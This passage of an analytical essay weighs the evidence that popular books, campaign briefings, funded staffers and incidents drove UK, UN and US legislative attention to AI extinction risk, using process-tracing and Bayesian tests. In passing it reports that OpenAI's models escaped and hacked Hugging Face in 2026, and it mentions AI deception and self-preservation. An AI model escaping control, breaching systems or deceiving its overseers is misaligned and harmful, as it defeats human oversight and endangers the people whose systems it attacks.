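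Fairfax gave much better evidence of a book's influence. He told the Lords that he had had a lifelong interest in the subject since reading *The Silicon Idol*, by an Oxford astrophysicist, and that he had first spoken on the subject there in his twenties (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The book came out in 1984, three decades before *Superintelligence*. Fairfax was saying, long after the event, that a popular book had changed what he did in office, although its only visible results were speeches. He also recommended *Ex Machina*, a film in which an AI escapes from its maker, but he thanked ControlAI for help with the speech itself.

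Peers can prepare for a debate like this by reading briefings instead of a book. The House of Lords Library published a briefing for the 8 January debate, with an estimated reading time of 15 minutes, and Viscount Camrose mentioned the briefing's definition of artificial general intelligence. Baroness Ritchie thanked ControlAI's advisers for their briefings.

Speakers who cited an authority mostly chose people who build AI or have won prizes for it. Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith and Ritchie referred to the 2023 statement on extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Fairfax based his question on a warning from the head of MI5. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, a former Defence Secretary retiring from the Lords also cited AI scientists and chief executives when he compared the danger to nuclear war. This is a sensible way to persuade a sceptical minister, who can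 dismiss a campaigner more easily than a company boss warning about his own product. It also means a peer might have read Yudkowsky and Soares and agreed with them, but quoted someone else.

Some speakers referred to other popular authors. On 29 January, Lord Patel mentioned Yuval Noah Harari, a bestselling historian who also has a fellowship at CSER. Lord Clement-Jones, who had served on the extreme risks committee with Rees, discussed Stuart Russell's "control problem" in both debates and Mustafa Suleyman's "containment problem" in the earlier one. Russell's *Human Compatible* and Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* are popular books on these problems, but Clement-Jones named neither book, so a search by title would miss both references.

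One possible trace of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the description of AI systems as "grown". The book has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted", about how engineers train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them. On 8 January, Baroness Foster said that modern AI systems are not built piece by piece like a machine "but grown". Three weeks later, Clement-Jones also called them "grown". The wording is close to the book's, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used the same comparison in an essay in April 2025, five months before the book came out. Clement-Jones referred to Amodei in the same passage, and Foster thanked ControlAI for its support in the later debate. Either the essay or a briefing is at least as likely a source as the book.

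Fairfax urged ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. These requests also resemble what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but they match ControlAI's aims too. More than 125 UK lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign by July 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Of the ten members of the Lords who spoke before the minister on 29 January, five favoured a moratorium or a ban. The other five doubted that it could work or objected to it. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Lord Markham worried that a one-sided halt would let North Korea develop the technology first.

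The government agreed to none of Fairfax's requests. It answered a question from Hunt on 26 January, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), by saying that people still disagreed about what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it. Lord Leong replied on 8 January that ministers were preparing for possible rapid progress in AI, and pointed to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under control. Baroness Lloyd, replying on 29 January, defended the policy of regulating most AI where people use it and declined to speculate about new laws.

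## Tracing causes: popular media against insider networks

A transcript can prove that an adviser met a politician, and a bibliography can prove that someone knew of a book, but neither proves that the meeting or the book changed anything. Political scientists face the same problem with any one-time decision, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2021 without *The Precipice*, for example. One method they use is process tracing, in which the researcher lists the rival explanations of an event, works out what traces each would have left if it were true, and looks for those traces. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, calls them diagnostic evidence. For influence on policy, this evidence is mostly the order of events, records of who had access to officials, drafts that show who wrote the text, and officials' own statements about what influenced them.

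### Hoops and smoking guns

Collier sorts evidence by whether it must exist if the explanation is true and whether finding it would be enough to confirm the explanation. The table applies his four tests to an invented claim that a popular book prompted a senator to write a bill.

| Test | Must the explanation pass? | Does passing confirm it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The senator has a copy of the book on her shelf |
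| Hoop | Yes | No | She could have read the book before she began work on the bill |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | She wrote in her diary that week that the book gave her the idea |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | A full record of her reading and meetings has the idea in the book and nowhere else |

If the senator's staff had circulated a draft of the bill before the author wrote the book, the claim that the book led to the bill would fail the hoop test, and the analyst could drop it. Passing the test adds little support, because thousands of other books also came out before the bill. A diary entry crediting the book would almost settle the matter, but few senators keep diaries, so the lack of one barely weakens the claim.

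Andrew Bennett, writing in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), noted that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, in which the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. The rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of it if the explanation is false)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability that the book prompted the bill, or odds of 1 to 4. The book must have come first if it prompted the bill, but suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it came first even if it didn't. Learning that the book came first then doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 per cent. Now suppose that a senator would write such a diary entry 20 per cent of the time if the book had prompted her bill and 1 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Finding the entry would multiply the original odds by 20, raising the probability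 from 20 to 83 per cent. Searching a complete diary and not finding it would lower the probability only to 17 per cent.

A politician who admired a bestseller has little reason to hide it, so if nobody in a legislature ever mentions the book, that is some evidence against its influence. The lack of any public mention of a private conversation with an adviser is much weaker evidence, because neither the politician nor the adviser would normally make it public.

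Mahoney, another political scientist, points out that hoop and smoking-gun tests become weaker straw-in-the-wind tests when the analyst has considerable doubts about the evidence. Politicians' statements about their sources often support only a straw-in-the-wind test, because a politician who wants to persuade colleagues will cite whoever impresses them most.

Collier at first treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive. In a 2019 addendum, he endorsed Sherry Zaks's argument that they can also be compatible. An official might agree to a briefing because she saw a review of the adviser's book, and then change her mind because of the briefing. The book and the network would both have been necessary in that case, so it would be a mistake to credit only one.

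### Which came first, access or publicity?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, thinks longtermists sought influence among insiders before they sought public support. Torres made this argument in Salon's *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), written during the publicity for *What We Owe the Future*. In Torres's account, longtermists first gained influence in governments, encouraged people to take well-paid jobs and donate, and courted billionaires such as Elon Musk. They then tried to win over the public with a media blitz around MacAskill. Torres acknowledged that longtermists don't describe their own work this way.

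The chronology only partly fits Torres's account. Researchers were talking to UN staff years before *The Precipice* came out, as Torres would expect. But *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Musk, Torres's main example of a billionaire persuaded in private, had publicly recommended it. So a trade book was already contributing to the persuasion that Torres places in the private phase.

Much of Torres's evidence concerns motives. Torres suspects that Ord chose one in six partly because those are the odds of Russian roulette, which readers will remember and find alarming but not hopeless. Torres also suspects that MacAskill left vast populations of digital people out of his book to avoid putting readers off. MacAskill had told a Reddit user that he wanted to discuss digital minds but ran out of space. Torres may be right about either author, but careful presentation doesn't guarantee that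 an argument will reach officials, who may also hear a poorly presented one from a friend.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described roughly the reverse order, in which publication leads to access. Once someone has a book coming out, a publicist can pitch the author to talk shows and journalists, and eventually senators may invite the author to testify. Alexander joked that the pages could contain dummy text for this purpose, since on his account a book gives its author access even to people who never read it.

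Whether the book or the contact with policymakers came first differs between authors. The UN consulted Ord after *The Precipice* came out, as Alexander would expect. But Yudkowsky appeared on a podcast with Congressman Dan Crenshaw in 2023, two years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he didn't need that book to reach a member of Congress.

On a third view, a book gives its author standing and a network turns that standing into meetings, as may have happened with Ord at the UN. Sales would then hardly matter once the book looked successful, and researchers with a popular book should get more invitations than equally expert colleagues without one. Nobody seems to have counted the invitations, although Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson gave evidence to the Lords committee on extreme risks as researchers, not as popular authors.

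Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, were more interested in who gains influence than in the order. Both study existential risk, and they worried that a small field, clustered in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and dependent on very rich donors, was gaining a say over questions that affect everyone. They pointed to the UN's use of "existential risks", Prime Minister Boris Johnson's reference to Ord, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which was passing researchers' advice to the UK government. They anticipated the objection that scholars aren't decision-makers and replied that scholars in this field intentionally seek influence.

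Cremer and Kemp's examples are good evidence that the field had reached officials, but they don't show how. Johnson, or his speechwriter, could have found Ord through the book, the think tank or a newspaper. The route matters for their worry about democracy because anyone can read and rebut a book, but critics can't answer a private briefing they don't know about.

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's parliamentary work, says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the group had no contacts in the UK Parliament at the beginning. It wrote to politicians who had never heard of it. By early 2026 she had led well over a hundred meetings, so ControlAI had become part of an insider network. It built that access in about a year, without a bestseller of its own.

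### Congress before the 2025 book

Lawmakers have paid growing attention to extinction from AI, mostly through speeches, hearings and draft bills. This attention has more possible causes than any event at the UN does. Between 2023 and 2026, scientists and company leaders signed public warnings, funders placed staff in congressional offices, campaigners held briefings, popular works came out and AI systems caused serious incidents.

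Even in January 2026, few members of Congress were paying attention to the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used one AI model to look up every member's public statements and another to score them. About 20 members took AGI seriously, and roughly a third of those worried mainly about losing a race with China. The search found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members. The author checked many of the quotations but warned that the scores were noisy.

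Lawmakers' awareness of AGI had begun to grow before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, complained that the senators and OpenAI's Sam Altman treated AI as no more than an important ordinary technology at a hearing in May 2025. On 25 June, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi explained AGI to a House committee by playing a clip from *The Matrix*, according to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress (2025). He also said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until it is known to be safe. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* judged that the awareness lawmakers showed at the June hearing would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

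The two hearings involved different committees, so they aren't a clean comparison. But the June hearing took place 12 weeks before the book was published, so the book fails the hoop test as the cause of that change. This assumes that no one on the committee saw the book early. Endorsers such as the retired general Jack Shanahan did, and a member of Congress could have too, but there is no sign that anyone on the committee had.

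*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, passes the test, but so do *Superintelligence* and *The Matrix*, so passing proves little. The choice of film is at best evidence of what Krishnamoorthi expected his colleagues to recognise.

### Officials who say what they read

Vice President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027* and worried about such things. This is one of the clearest statements by a senior official about a popular work on this subject. Asked about a pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause as well. The interview is very strong evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but weak evidence that it changed his mind, because he didn't say what he had thought before and didn't adopt a new policy.

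Representative Brad Sherman is the best example of the 2025 book influencing a policymaker. He held it up at a congressional hearing and recommended it. On the web page for his bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his staff wrote that the book's title summarises the risk and that they had consulted Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, when developing the bill. The bill would authorise research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation in AI systems.

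This is close to direct proof of influence, because Sherman's office credits an author by name for help with a specific proposal. It is weaker evidence that the book itself had an effect. In a 2007 speech, Sherman had already called engineered intelligence potentially more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons, so the book can't have caused his concern. Soares also helped in person, which counts as influence through a network. According to a participant in an online discussion of the hearing, several organisations working on existential risk had also been in contact with Sherman's office in recent years.

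The bill also differs from what the book recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, while Sherman's office proposes spending a few million dollars on research and considers a future pause unlikely. The page also relies on Altman's forecasts, the 2023 call for a six-month pause and findings in *Nature* on deceptive AI models. The book probably gave Sherman, who already agreed with its warning, a good way to express it, and may have led to the consultation with Soares.

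Other lawmakers mostly name scientists. In the January 2026 census, Representative Don Beyer said that Congress couldn't ignore the worries of people like Geoffrey Hinton, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz referred to experts who helped create AI. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) describes a long statement in which Senator Sanders cited Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the 2023 letter. Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, explained his growing worry by comparing AI algorithms with living organisms, many of which evolved to deceive.

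None of the quotations printed in the census names a popular book, but they were chosen to show members' views, not their reading, so a fuller search could find some that do. The references to Hinton pass the order test, since he and other scientists gave their warnings in 2023, but members of Congress, like peers, may cite a scientist for an argument they first met elsewhere. The references are good evidence that expert warnings made the subject respectable, but much weaker evidence of where each politician first encountered it.

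### Meetings, fellows and lobbyists

In the UK Parliament, personal briefings have left the clearest evidence of influence. ControlAI began systematic briefings in November 2024, ten months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out and more than a year before the superintelligence debates of winter 2025–26. Its staff explain the danger to politicians and ask them to support a statement that opens by citing warnings from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, counted 125 signatories by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the others in the devolved legislatures. Of the politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5 per cent signed afterwards.

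That is the closest this case comes to a before-and-after measurement. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who decline, so the rate would be lower for Parliament as a whole. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with people who didn't yet support the campaign, this rate would have produced only about 78 signatories, leaving dozens who joined some other way. García Martínez says that once 40 or 50 politicians had signed, they began to introduce their colleagues. She also credits deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

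The figures come partly from ControlAI. Both writers declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that some of ControlAI's staff founded. But the signatures are public, and politicians have thanked the group in debates. ControlAI also helped draft an amendment that the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled in March 2026. It would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, and the Commons had not considered it when lgonza's post appeared.

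Public pressure contributed much less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails through its website, but lgonza credits the emails with only five to ten signatories. Mass campaigns can achieve far more. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in May 2005, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. By then most people had accepted that climate change was real, whereas ControlAI had to explain to politicians what superintelligence is.

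AI companies also use direct contact, on a much larger scale. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. The comparison is uneven because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, but it suggests one reason why peers have debated a ban on superintelligence while ministers have not agreed to anything like it.

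ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members and staff of the US Congress since mid-2025. By lgonza's count, only 18 of them were members. The briefings could have contributed to congressional interest in late 2025 and 2026, but they began too late to explain much of what members knew by June 2025.

Funded staff have closer access than any visiting campaigner. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes AI and biosecurity staffers who work in congressional offices and are funded by Open Philanthropy. They have an obvious opportunity for influence because many offices have no one who understands the technology, a gap that Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes as impossible to ignore. A memo or an early draft would show whether a staffer put extinction on a member's agenda, but offices rarely release such documents. Senator Cory Booker told POLITICO that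 he worried about a "Terminator nightmare" but stressed the immediacy of AI already in use, such as software that sorts job applications. At least on that occasion, the well-funded network had not persuaded him to put extinction first.

Some organisations both write for the public and meet legislators. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits ControlAI's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. One witness was Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Their book may have made Bourgon a more attractive witness, but ControlAI attributes the hearings to its own campaigning.

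### The Hugging Face breach and a resignation

Interest in Washington rose sharply in September 2026, and two events could explain it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its escaped models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September, Jacob Coxon published a resignation post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, connects lawmakers' proposals to the cyber incidents. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that the resignation had "jolted awake" some members of Congress.

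The dates don't show which of the two events was the cause. Rozen reported for Reuters that Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to ask about the breach. The subject of his letter points to the July incident, but he sent it weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and within days of Coxon's post. The summer recess could explain some of the delay. The two events may also have reinforced each other, since a warning that AI could escape human control is easier to believe after an AI system has escaped from a test.

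Some lawmakers were concerned before either event. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable that April at which the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Coxon's post probably didn't prompt the main Senate bill, by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, because AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft by 10 September. The post could still have made the bill more urgent or more likely to pass. Cruz described the bill's subject as catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, which are quite different from the takeover by superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

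This episode is the best evidence that popular media can move lawmakers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how, within days of Coxon's public post, an argument among specialists about the odds of extinction became a pressing question for legislators. No book is documented as having played a part. The post was unusual because it combined a very large audience with the authority of an insider who had worked at two leading AI companies.

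Sanders responded by arranging a private briefing for senators on 16 September with the experts Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Tegmark is a physicist who wrote *Life 3.0*, a popular book about AI, and leads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. It isn't clear from the guest list whether Sanders invited him for his book, his campaigning or his work as a physicist.

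### Asking policymakers directly

No survey seems to have asked officials what changed their minds about existential risk. The closest is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government or still did. The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Of those who also said how much risk of catastrophe they would accept, 61 per cent thought the actual risk was at least that high.

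The survey closed on 15 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't explain these answers. But no earlier survey asked the same kind of questions, so nobody can tell whether concern had risen after the 2025 book. Loss of control also needn't mean extinction. More than 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are a poor guide to the average official. The project also belongs to the network whose influence is in question. The Future of Life Institute funded it, and Shanahan, who had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, co-wrote the foreword.

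A larger survey did ask policymakers about their sources, though not on existential risk. In *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026), 27 per cent of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. The same share named experts and web searches. Officials may therefore also encounter Bostrom's argument through chatbots, without his name attached.

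Members of Congress are hard to question. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a journalist classified the members' views and emailed all of them to check. Ten agreed to an interview and 38 sent statements, together fewer than one in ten members. Those who answer a question about their reading might be the ones who want to mention a book.

### The UN, UK and AI cases by route

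The table compares the evidence for each route. The UK rows cover the Lords inquiry into extreme risks and the government's response. The later British debates on superintelligence are in the AI rows.

| Case | Route | Order and access | Most informative trace | Weight of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Popular book | *The Precipice* came out 18 months before *Our Common Agenda* | The UN listed it as a reference | Possible source of vocabulary |
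| UN | Advisers and campaigners | Ord advised the UN; the Simon Institute worked with its staff | Accounts of Ord's advice; the institute's plan | Plausible for wording; extent unknown |
| UN | Outside event | COVID-19 struck before the drafting | Guterres presented the proposals on major risks as lessons from it | Strong |
| UK | Popular book | *The Precipice* came out seven months before the Lords inquiry | Johnson's reference to Ord | Good for reach, weak for policy |
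| UK | Advisers and researchers | Rees sat on the committee; colleagues testified | The committee quoted Nelson | Strong for parts of the report, weak for the government's decisions |
| UK | Outside event | COVID-19 struck before the inquiry | Reforms addressed failures the pandemic had exposed | Strong |
| AI | Books and their press coverage | The 2025 book came out after interest in Congress had begun to grow | Sherman's page for his bill | Some influence on one bill; weak for wider attention |
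| AI | Online scenarios and posts | *AI 2027* came out before the June 2025 hearing; Coxon's post came just before the surge of September 2026 | Vance's statement; lawmakers' reactions to Coxon | Strong for reach and for urgency in 2026 |
| AI | Warnings by scientists and company leaders | Public from 2023 | Lawmakers cite them by name | Strong for making the subject respectable |
| AI | Funded fellows | Worked inside congressional offices | No public memo or draft | Plausible but untested |
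| AI | Campaigners' briefings | From 2024 in the UK, from mid-2025 in the US | Signatures after meetings; Sobel's amendment | Strong in the UK Parliament, modest in Congress |
| AI | Company lobbying | Frequent access to UK ministers; comments on the US Senate draft | Records of ministerial meetings | Plausible for the content of laws, weak for attention to extinction |
| AI | Incidents of 2026 | The breach came after attention had begun to grow | Hawley's letter to OpenAI | Strong for urgency in 2026, none for earlier attention |
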